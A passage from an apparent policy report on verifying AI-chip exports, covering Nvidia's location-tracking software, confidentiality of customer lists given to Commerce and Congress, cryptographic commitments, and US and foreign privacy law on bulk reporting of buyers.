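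It might also have revealed the imports that followed Nvidia's block. Chips that Nvidia thought a server maker had sold to someone else could have started reporting from a Megaspeed site. But Megaspeed would have had to install the software, and a company that Nvidia has refused to supply has little reason to do so. Nvidia could address this by requiring server makers to make installation a condition of sale to their customers.

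The requirement applies only to foreign companies that rent out chips. It apparently would not cover a trading company that claims to be buying for its own research, or an American-owned cloud company. Whether the programme would have covered the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, or Shao's alleged front companies, depends on what business those companies said they were in.

Nvidia would have to enforce the requirement, possibly against one of its largest customers in the region. A customer that breaks Nvidia's terms may lose its supply of chips, but it doesn't commit an export offence just by switching off the software. The programme is a change for Nvidia, which has opposed tighter controls in the past. BIS's role in audits gives outsiders some chance to test whether the programme works. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia also wants the government to limit the types and quantities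 of chips that companies may sell to countries of concern.

### Who is using the chips remotely

All of these checks track the chips rather than who uses them. If a Malaysian data centre rents its H100s to a Chinese company, an inspector will still find every server in place, Fleet Intelligence will show the right address, and the customer list will name the right owner.

To find out about the tenant, someone has to ask the data centre. Its contracts and payment records should identify the company that rents the chips, and perhaps that company's owner. They may not identify anyone to whom the tenant resells computing time. The customer list can still help by showing regulators which data centres are large enough to be worth asking.

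The tenant's purpose is even harder to establish. A data centre can measure how busy its chips are and how much data passes between them. Thousands of chips running at full load for weeks and constantly exchanging data suggest that the tenant is training a large model. Demand that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests that it is serving users. Neither pattern shows whether the model is for a bank or a missile designer. Inspecting the model itself would expose the customer's most valuable property to the data centre.

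The same uncertainty applies to the allegation that some of Megaspeed's customers had military ties. Even a complete customer list would not show what those customers did with the computing power. Investigators would need evidence from the customers themselves, such as contracts, messages or the models they trained, and most of that evidence would be in China.

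## Commercial confidentiality and who may see the list

A customer list reveals less than the models running on the chips would, but buyers and sellers both have reasons to keep it private. People often know that a company buys Nvidia's chips, but the number and type it bought last month are usually secret.

### What a dated list gives away

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company buys 600 H100s in December 2026 and 600 B200s the following April. Anyone who saw both entries could work out that its computing power was about to more than triple, from 9.5 million to 31 million TPP. A rival might learn this before the new chips were in service, in time to cut its own prices or approach the same tenants. If a company develops its own models, someone who saw its entries could also estimate how large a model it could train next.

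The list also reveals information about the seller's business. When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first, and a customer that waited nine months could learn from the list that a competitor waited three. AMD already knows what it sells to each customer, so with Nvidia's figures it could calculate its share of that customer's purchases. It could also see which customers' chips were due for replacement.

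The Select Committee also asked for destinations, which would be useful to thieves. An eight-chip H100 server contains $240,000 of chips, at $30,000 each, and weighs about 130 kilograms, so a van could carry several. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose which companies to hack for their models. If the list became public, smugglers could check which of their front companies were on it.

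Records of old sales are much less sensitive than records of recent ones. An A100 purchase from 2020 reveals little about a company's present capacity, but a Blackwell order placed a month before the committee's letter reveals its plans. Nvidia could have handed over the older records with little commercial harm and negotiated how the committee would handle the recent ones.

### What is already public

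American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name the customer. Nvidia reported three such direct customers for fiscal 2025, at 12%, 11% and 11%. Ten percent of its revenue that year was about $13 billion, roughly 870 times the cost of 500 H100s. Megaspeed would have fallen below that threshold even if it had bought its nearly $12 billion of chips directly from Nvidia in a single year.

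Buyers often reveal more about chip purchases than sellers do. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and the research company Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024. The largest companies would therefore lose little if their names appeared on a list. A private cloud company with 2,000 chips could lose more, because outsiders may have no estimate of its purchases.

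Nvidia's accounts became less informative about Singapore when the company began sorting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing address. It made the change in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a few months after the Commerce Department asked for its records on Megaspeed. In a December 2026 letter, senators on the Senate finance and banking committees asked whether Nvidia wanted to hide its ties to Megaspeed from investors. They cited a press report that the Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating the company's accounting.

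Nvidia said it switched to reporting revenue by customers' headquarters because this gives "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". That is plausible, since lawmakers had recently treated its Singapore billing figure as a sign of smuggling, which Nvidia thought was a misreading. Accounting rules also let a company choose how to assign revenue to countries if it discloses its method. But Nvidia could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing both sets of figures, which would not have identified any customer. The old method, which used billing locations, wouldn't have exposed Megaspeed either. Megaspeed bought mostly through server makers, so many of its chips may have counted as sales to the places where those companies were billed.

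### When the Commerce Department has the list

Under federal law, business information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find out. A dated list of chip orders would probably qualify. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose such information without legal authority. An official who does so faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. Other laws can authorize disclosure, so the protection depends on how the government got the list and who has it.

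| How the holder got the list | Main limit on publication | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, under the export rules | ECRA | Commerce secretary |
| Commerce, in a compulsory industry survey | Defense Production Act | President |
| Census Bureau, in customs filings | Title 13 of the U.S. Code | Commerce secretary |
| A committee, from Commerce | ECRA | The full committee |
| A committee, from the company | House rules and the committee's own practice | The committee, often in effect its chair |

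ECRA's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, covers licence applications, required reports and evidence from investigations. The Commerce Department must withhold these from the public unless the secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. The clause doesn't require the secretary to warn the company first. The company would also struggle to challenge the decision in court, because ECRA exempts the department's work under it from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue agencies. The secretary could therefore quickly expose a suspected front company, but an honest company named by mistake would have little recourse.

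The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* separately protects customs filings by allowing the government to use them only for official purposes, which include export enforcement.

A journalist could request the list under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. FOIA exempts records that another law keeps secret, so a request for export licence files would normally fail. A second exemption, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, matters more if a company gave the department the list voluntarily.

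The Supreme Court interpreted that second exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

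A chip seller that never names its customers could meet that test if the government promised to keep its customer list confidential. The Court did not decide whether such a promise is necessary, so a seller that volunteers a list should ask for the promise in writing. It should also expect less protection for customers it has already named in press releases.

### When Congress has the list

FOIA's exemptions don't allow an agency to withhold records from Congress, and FOIA doesn't give the public access to Congress's own files. Under ECRA, confidential export records that a committee gets from Commerce stay confidential unless the full committee decides otherwise. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States also covers staff, whom ECRA's clause doesn't mention. Under its *Confidentiality of information* section in the U.S. Code, neither members of Congress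 nor their staff may disclose companies' confidential reports unless the law requires or authorises it.

Even these limits are hard to enforce against a member of Congress. In November 2026, Brian Mast published chip licence records that showed the names of Chinese buyers and the quantities BIS had approved for them, in some cases only six months after approval. If a chairman published such records without the full committee's decision, a company would probably have trouble suing him, because the Constitution protects legislative work from lawsuits.

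ECRA's limits don't apply if Nvidia gives the same list directly to a committee. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply either, since the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the Act's history to suggest that it was meant to cover Congress or its employees. The House Select Committee on the CCP's rules on records cover publishing votes and opening archives, and contain no promise to keep business documents confidential.

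The general rules of the House add some protection by requiring a committee to authorise the release of evidence it took in closed session. However, documents that a company sends in answer to a letter don't automatically count as closed-session evidence. The rules also give every member of the House access to committee records, so a company that sends its customer list to one committee is trusting 435 members and some of their staff to keep it confidential.

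Companies have sought stronger guarantees in court and failed. In 1976 a Senate subcommittee asked the Federal Trade Commission for its files on oil companies' coal and uranium holdings. Exxon and two other companies wanted ten days' notice before the commission handed over their secrets, and an assurance that nothing would be made public without a majority vote. Judge MacKinnon (1978), in *Exxon Corporation, Appellant, v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, refused both, writing that courts "must presume that the committees of Congress will exercise their powers responsibly". The commission's statute expressly protected the "names of customers" from publication, but not from disclosure to Congress.

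MacKinnon added that a company could take action against a member or employee who leaked its secrets. But it couldn't successfully sue a member for reading out a customer's name at a hearing, because the Constitution protects legislative work. It might be able to sue if the member repeated the name in a press release, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that this protection doesn't cover press releases and newsletters.

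Covington explains that some agencies must notify a company before they give Congress its confidential files. ECRA does not require this notice, so Nvidia might learn from the press that a committee had its licence applications.

Documents that a company hands over can be quoted publicly and used against its commercial interests, as happened with Nvidia's records on DeepSeek. The Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted them in a January letter, which it put online and publicised in a press release, *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The committee used the records to argue for restrictions that would hurt Nvidia's sales.

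The commercial damage was probably small. The letter attributes a training figure to Nvidia's internal reporting, but DeepSeek had published that figure in almost the same words more than a year earlier. Nvidia had also already announced that it was offering DeepSeek's model to business customers. A list of orders would have contained far more that competitors didn't know. Given how the committee treated the DeepSeek records, companies have little reason to expect that it would have kept such a list secret.

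Congress has occasionally set tighter limits on its own access to information, and the Congressional Research Service gives tax returns as an example. Only the tax committees can get them directly. Other committees need a resolution of the House or Senate and must receive them in closed session. The senators could request Nvidia's returns once they chair the Senate Finance Committee, but the returns wouldn't include a customer list. One form gives totals by country and names only companies within Nvidia's own group, although the senators' letter describes it as naming foreign sources of revenue.

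### The 2021 request to chipmakers

The closest precedent for the 500-chip request came in September 2021, when a chip shortage was stopping car factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) gave companies until 8 November to fill in a form about their sales, stocks, delivery times and order backlogs. Sellers were to list the top three customers for the products with the largest backlogs, and each customer's share of sales.

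Answering was voluntary, and companies could file a confidential version of the form along with a public one that left out business secrets. But many objected to giving the American government their customers' names at all. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021), the general counsel of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) told reporters, "TSMC absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data." Taiwan's economy ministry said that its chipmakers would not supply trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

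South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. KED Global's *Semiconductor shortages* notes that neither Samsung nor TSMC publishes a client list. Foundries have a particular reason for secrecy because they make chips for rival companies, and Samsung also competes with some of its own customers.

The Japan Times (2021) reported concern in China that the United States would use the answers to sanction Chinese companies. The worry was reasonable because American rules had forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei a year earlier.

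Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act to compel answers. On the day of the deadline, she told Bloomberg that the head of every major chip producer had promised to supply the data the department had requested. But TSMC said it had included no information on specific customers. Samsung also left out customer information, citing its contracts and its consultations with the department. Raimondo's statement and Samsung's are hard to reconcile unless the department had agreed to accept less than the form asked for.

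The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses and published the results as medians in January 2022. It reported that buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Supply Chain Connect reported that their median stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. In the department's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, the administration used the findings to press Congress for $52 billion to support American chipmaking.

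The survey therefore measured the shortage without customers' names. It was much less suited to another of Raimondo's aims, finding out where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them. Such a survey would also be poorly suited to finding smugglers, because one company's 8,000 diverted chips would barely change a median. BIS has more leverage over AI chip sellers than it had in 2021, because it can refuse to license their next shipment.

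### Foreign laws against disclosure

Foreign law may prevent some companies from answering. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, organisations in China need the government's approval to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities. In serious cases, violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose their business licence.

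A demand from BIS during an investigation would probably fall under the article. A congressional committee is neither a court nor a law-enforcement agency, so Nvidia could argue that the article doesn't cover a committee's requests. A Chinese distributor that relied on that argument without asking its government would be taking a risk. The law is less of an obstacle for sales records that Nvidia keeps in California, although China also claims authority over data handling abroad that harms its national security.

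American courts don't automatically excuse a company from disclosing information because a foreign law forbids it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French ban on disclosure did not take away an American court's power to order it. The judge has to weigh the interests of both countries. A company could therefore be fined in China for complying with an American order and penalized in the United States for refusing.

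The same law could complicate licensed sales of H200s, which depend on the Chinese buyer's list of remote users. The buyer gives that list to a company, but everyone involved knows it will reach BIS. If the Chinese authorities objected, the exporter couldn't meet the licence conditions.

Nvidia has also made private promises to Chinese regulators, but the ones now known concern technology, not customers' names. The Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reports Tim Teter's testimony about Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. China's competition regulator had to approve the deal because Mellanox had Chinese customers. Nvidia promised not to move key technology to the United States, where regulations might have cut those customers off.

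The House Select Committee on China called this promise a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party". Teter described it as a condition of a merger review, intended to keep the products available in China. Nothing he is reported to have said suggests that it stops Nvidia from naming its Chinese buyers. Redactions hid the promise in the documents, but Moolenaar revealed it in a statement on 2 December, the day of Teter's interview (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Redactions may therefore not keep information secret for long if lawmakers can question someone who knows it.

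### Ways to reveal less

Sellers could report how many of each type of chip they sold in each country, without naming buyers. But these totals can still reveal a company's purchases. If only two companies in Brunei bought B200s, each could subtract its own purchases from the total to learn the other's. Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding figures that depend on very few companies.

BIS could compare the totals with a country's supply of data-centre power and notice when more chips were arriving than the country could power, but it couldn't tell which company to inspect. The Select Committee had a similar problem in April 2025, when it had Nvidia's revenue for Singapore and wanted to know which customers it came from.

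BIS could receive the full list and give Congress only statistics. The list would keep most of its value for enforcement, because BIS could check the names against its licence files and intelligence reports. But legislators couldn't tell whether BIS was acting on the information. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department was already investigating while the chips kept arriving.

Congress would have to amend ECRA to create this arrangement, since the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can currently request the records. A milder version would let members read the list at the department without taking copies. Committees sometimes agree to similar terms for classified documents.

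An independent auditor, such as an accounting or inspection firm, could read the seller's records, visit some of the buyers and report only suspicious cases to BIS. The January 2026 rule already relies on an independent laboratory to test chips bound for China. The auditor could also certify that the seller had asked the right questions, which a list of names can't show.

A seller that pays its own auditor may prefer one that finds little, so BIS would need to choose the auditor or check its work. The auditor would lack BIS's access to intelligence and its power to demand records from other companies. If each seller had a different auditor, nobody would notice a buyer that split its orders among sellers. A single auditor for the whole industry could notice, but it would hold the complete list that companies were trying to protect.

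**Cryptographic commitments.** A seller could also fix its records now and reveal them only if BIS later had a reason to ask. For each sale, it would compute

*c* = H(*m*, *r*)

Here *m* is the record of the sale, *r* is a long random number that the seller keeps secret, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The seller gives BIS only *c*, the hash of *m* and *r* together. If BIS later asks about the sale, the seller reveals *m* and *r*, and BIS recomputes *c* to check that nobody has changed the record. Orders are easy to guess, so without *r*, a rival that obtained *c* could hash entries like "Meta, 10,000 H100s, March" until one matched.

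The seller can use a Merkle tree to combine all its commitments into a single value. To prove that one sale was among a million, it would need to reveal only that sale and about 20 hashes. Other commitment schemes let BIS check a total without seeing the separate amounts. If three distributors had each sold 400 chips to companies under common ownership, they could prove that the total was 1,200 without disclosing their individual sales, though someone would first have to know that the three companies had the same owner.

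Commitments would be most useful for preserving evidence. A seller couldn't replace a buyer's name undetected after an investigation began, although it could still refuse to open the record or claim to have lost it. BIS could no longer browse the list for unfamiliar companies, which is how it might find a smuggler that nobody suspects.

BIS could recover part of that ability with private set intersection, a method for comparing two lists without revealing the entries that don't match. BIS could check its suspects against a seller's customers without telling the seller whom it suspects. The method can't find a front company that isn't yet on BIS's list, and none of this cryptography can verify that the seller recorded the right buyer. If a distributor enters a front company's name instead of Megaspeed's, the commitment will preserve the false name.

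## Privacy and the limits on bulk collection of customer records

Trade secret laws protect the companies on a customer list, but a seller's files also contain personal information. Almost every name on the Select Committee's list would have belonged to a company, a university or a government body, because few individuals buy 500 accelerators. However, the server maker that received the Malaysian cloud company's order for 600 H100s may hold copies of the directors' passports, the founders' home addresses and the phone number of the engineer who placed the order. The phone number is probably on the engineer's business card, but the passport copies are more sensitive because a thief could use one to open a bank account.

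Checks on remote access reach more people than checks on chip sales, because a cloud company can have thousands of customers. Some are individuals, such as a doctoral student who rents eight H100s for a weekend. A researcher may not want competitors to learn about an unpublished project, and a human-rights group analysing leaked police files may not want any government to know where it rents its computers.

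### Bank reports, hotel registers and holiday rentals

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's papers, and courts treat business records as papers. The most relevant cases for customer reports involve banks, hotels and home rentals.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act, including its requirement that banks report cash transactions over $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this requirement, reasoning that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and that companies have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret". An agency may demand information if it has the authority to ask, the demand is definite enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court noted that the regulations covered only abnormally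 large transactions. It also upheld a separate requirement to report money entering or leaving the country, mainly because those transactions crossed a border.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the cash reports violated the customers' own rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to make a cash transaction large enough to be reported. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, added that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that reports from bookshops and hardware stores would also be useful to the government.

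Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court made it much harder for customers to object. Federal agents had used subpoenas to get a suspected bootlegger's records from his banks. The Court held that he had no protected interest in the records because they belonged to the banks and he had given the banks the information voluntarily. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, an American cloud company that tells Nvidia how many chips it wants usually can't invoke the Fourth Amendment if Nvidia passes the number on to the government.

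Nvidia can still object on its own behalf, as a group of motel owners did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced a penalty. Without that option, it warned, officers might use inspections "as a pretext to harass business owners". The ruling did not affect the duty to keep a register, and the Court said that a simple administrative subpoena would satisfy the Constitution if the owner could contest it.

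New York City went further in 2018 with a law that required home-rental websites to report every short-term rental each month, with the host's name, address, phone number and income from the site. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), U.S. District Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He called the scale of the reports "breathtaking", since Airbnb alone would have had to report more than 700,000 bookings had the law applied in 2016. The city had no reason to suspect most of the hosts, and the law set no end date and no limits on how officials could use or share the data. The judge calculated that, under the city's first explanation of the penalties, Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for refusing to report for a year.

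Engelmayer also noted that the city had sent the two websites in the case only 15 targeted subpoenas, which was poor evidence that ordinary investigation didn't work. The Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, points out that the injunction rested on the companies' privacy rights rather than the hosts'. A chip seller could make the same argument about its customer list.

The decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Airbnb settled with the city in 2020 and the city then narrowed the law, so no appeals court ruled on it.

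### What phone-location cases change

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of phone-location records. It ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain them, even though the phone company holds them. People can hardly avoid creating these records, which can show visits to a doctor or a political meeting.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection in June to location data held by Google, even when the data covers only two hours. Google's system logged a phone's location about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the vote was 6–3, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the six justices in the majority. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but criticised the third-party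 doctrine as a whole.

Kagan's opinion repeats that phone locations are "qualitatively different" from bank records, so *Miller* still stands. A chip order is much more like a bank record, because a company places it deliberately and it reveals little about anyone's private life. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the ruling protects any sensitive personal data held by third parties. If lower courts read the ruling that way, a cloud company's logs of what a researcher ran might gain protection, though the number of chips a data centre bought probably wouldn't.

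### A subpoena, an annual report and a location feed

A subpoena for one customer list is the easiest demand to defend. It covers a fixed period, and a seller that refuses a subpoena from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can take its objections to a judge before facing a contempt penalty. A company that refuses a congressional subpoena may not get that chance, but *Patel* was about inspections by officials, and courts are unlikely to use it to overturn Congress's much older procedures.

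An annual report from every chip seller falls between the bank reports and New York's law.

| | Cash reports (*Shultz*) | New York rental reports | Annual report on buyers of 500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | People moving over $10,000 in cash | Every short-term host | Large buyers, mostly organisations |
| How often | After each transaction | Monthly | Yearly |
| Cross-border trade | Covered by separate reports | No | Yes, for exports |
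| Suspicion needed | No | No | No |
| Result in court | Upheld | Blocked | Untested |

The chip report would probably survive a legal challenge if applied to exports, because it would cover only unusually large purchases of goods that the government already controls, and no more than 2,000 buyers for every million chips sold. If BIS collected the reports under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the act's confidentiality rules would also apply. A threshold of eight chips would make the report more like New York's. A report on domestic sales would be harder to defend because the government could not rely on its power over foreign commerce.

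The government might also argue that chip exporters belong to a closely regulated industry, with little right to keep their records private. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for only four industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Export licensing is strict, but most chip sales needed no licence until a few years ago. BIS would be safer if it let sellers contest a reporting demand before fining them. It could also make the report a condition of a licence exemption, as it did in November 2026, so that a seller who objects can apply for a licence instead.

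Continuous location data from chips raises a different problem. A server's location reveals far less than a phone's, because a server may stay in the same rack for years and does not travel with a person. But in *Chatrie* the Court cited a 1984 case in which it held that tracking an object inside a private home is a search, because it shows whether the object is there. That objection would apply to a tracking requirement that covered graphics cards in home computers, but mostly not to one limited to data-centre accelerators. Even so, a law that sent every reading to BIS indefinitely would have some of the faults of New York's. BIS would have a stronger case if Nvidia kept the readings and BIS subpoenaed those of a particular customer.

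### Foreign buyers and the border

The Malaysian company has almost no constitutional protection of its own. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The Malaysian company would therefore depend on Nvidia or another American company to object, which may not want to fight the agency that licenses its sales.

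American officials can also conduct routine searches of people and goods at the border without a warrant or any suspicion. The Court relied on this in *Shultz*, reasoning that if officials may examine travellers' belongings, they may also require reports of money crossing the border. A report on exported chips is less intrusive than opening the crate. The argument is weaker for servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because they never reach an American border. For those, the government would have to rely on its power to regulate foreign trade in goods made with American technology.

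### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The rule would also have applied to foreign resellers of the companies' services. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the identity checks mainly as a defence against hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets, and compared them with know-your-customer rules in other industries. Companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. They would also have had to identify the owners of corporate customers.

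According to a summary on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, the checks would have covered both current and prospective customers, and companies would have had a year to set them up. The commerce secretary could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

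Cloud companies objected that the proposal was too vague. The i2Coalition (2024), an internet infrastructure trade group, told the department that its definition of a cloud product lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also complained that the proposal required companies to design "risk-based" checks without specifying what would suffice. Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024) reports that BSA, which represents large software companies, also asked for changes.

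The proposal would also have affected Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone to some extent. An American who wanted to rent a server anonymously might have had to give up anonymity to prove the rule didn't apply to them.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the AI-training reports. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them. Data centres' checks on their tenants under the November 2026 rule now serve part of the same purpose, but the companies mostly keep the results in their own files.

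The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer computing services to the public, such as cloud companies, from giving customer records to the government without the customer's consent or proper legal process. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a name, address and means of payment. In the Airbnb case, the U.S. District Court thought a privacy policy warning customers about such disclosures probably counted as consent. A cloud company that relies on its own policy should therefore make sure the policy mentions export enforcement.

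### European and Singaporean law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about a company's directors, owners and staff, but not the size of its chip order. If BIS asks a German distributor for its file on a Frankfurt data centre, the distributor cannot cite its duty under American law as a legal obligation under the GDPR. It needs another basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties.

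The distributor also needs a lawful way to send the data to Washington. Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign authority's order unless an international agreement supports it. Article 49 allows some transfers anyway, for example if the distributor needs to defend itself in a legal proceeding. European regulators read these exceptions narrowly, and they suit a single investigation much better than an annual report on every customer. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

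The distributor may be able to send the file to an American supplier that has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to companies. Once the file is in California, it is subject to American subpoenas. In 2022, however, the EU's Court of Justice protected owners' privacy by striking down a rule that had opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. The court left the authorities' access in place.

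Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act is easier to satisfy. It largely excludes business contact information, so a distributor can usually pass on a purchasing manager's name and office phone number. The Act still covers passport numbers and home addresses, so before sending them abroad, the distributor must normally ensure that the recipient will protect them to a comparable standard. BIS is unlikely to sign a contract promising that, so the simplest solution is to get the person's consent when the company places its order.

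A seller can avoid much of this conflict by reporting the buyer's company name, registration number and chip count while keeping the passport copies itself. BIS could then request personal documents for the few buyers it wanted to investigate.

### Whether a high threshold spares individuals

Civil-liberties groups have fought bulk demands for customer records mainly on behalf of ordinary people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported the motel owners in *Patel* and filed a brief in the Airbnb case. *Federal Court* (2019), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, stresses that New York wanted hosts' names and financial data "even when no unlawful conduct was suspected". An annual report by chip sellers would also cover buyers whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Sastry and colleagues share the concern about privacy.

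Supporters usually answer privacy objections by saying that a high threshold leaves ordinary people out. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The government would adjust the threshold over time to burden other developers as little as possible.

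This reply works well for chip sales, because someone who can spend $15 million on 500 H100s is rarely a private individual, and the seller can ignore everyone below the threshold. It works less well for rented chips under the November 2026 rule. If BIS counts Chinese tenants together, a data centre could rent eight H100s each to 94 small Chinese companies and stay just under the limit of 12 million TPP, but a 95th would put it over. To keep count, the data centre has to find out which of its small customers are Chinese companies, which means questioning the others too, including the doctoral student.

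BIS could reduce the intrusion on customers' privacy by letting data centre operators accept a simple declaration from anyone renting only a few chips and ask for documents only if the customer's use grows. A Chinese company could abuse this by opening dozens of small accounts in its employees' names. An operator might notice shared payment cards or jobs that run across several accounts, but only by monitoring its customers.

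### Limits on what officials may do with the files

Congress or BIS could limit the use of the reports to export enforcement. BIS could then use a founder's home address to trace missing chips, but immigration officials couldn't use it to look for the founder's relatives. American census law is already stricter, since not even the police or tax authorities may see a household's answers. The drawback is that an export investigator who found evidence of another serious crime couldn't report it, though a judge could be allowed to approve exceptions.

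Limiting the purposes for which BIS can use the records does little to protect customers if other agencies can copy them. ECRA directs officials to share information relevant to export enforcement with other enforcement agencies. BIS could require a written reason for each request and log who opened which record. Such limits would also make the reports easier to defend in court, since the absence of limits counted against New York.

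Sale records and identity documents need different retention periods. A record that 600 chips went to a Malaysian company may be useful for as long as the chips work. A seller needs a copy of a director's passport mainly to check who the director is, and could then delete the copy and keep a note of the check. That would protect the director if hackers stole the files, but an investigator could no longer find out whether the passport was forged.

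People also need a way to correct errors, because screening by name produces false matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court heard a case against a credit bureau that had marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a Treasury sanctions list because their first and last names were similar. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert. A chip seller could make the same mistake about a cloud company's director, and if the seller reported the false match to BIS, the company could have trouble buying from anyone.

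The Privacy Act of 1974 lets American citizens and permanent residents see and correct many federal records about themselves, but agencies can exempt investigative files. The act doesn't give these rights to companies or most foreigners, although a 2015 law extends parts of it to citizens of some allied countries. The Malaysian director would probably have to rely on BIS to make a correction voluntarily.

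A right to correct a record is of little use to someone who doesn't know the record exists. BIS could tell buyers when a report contributed to its decision to refuse them a licence, but an immediate notice might lead a smuggler to move the chips. BIS could delay the notice for a fixed period, and an official outside the investigation could decide whether to extend the delay.
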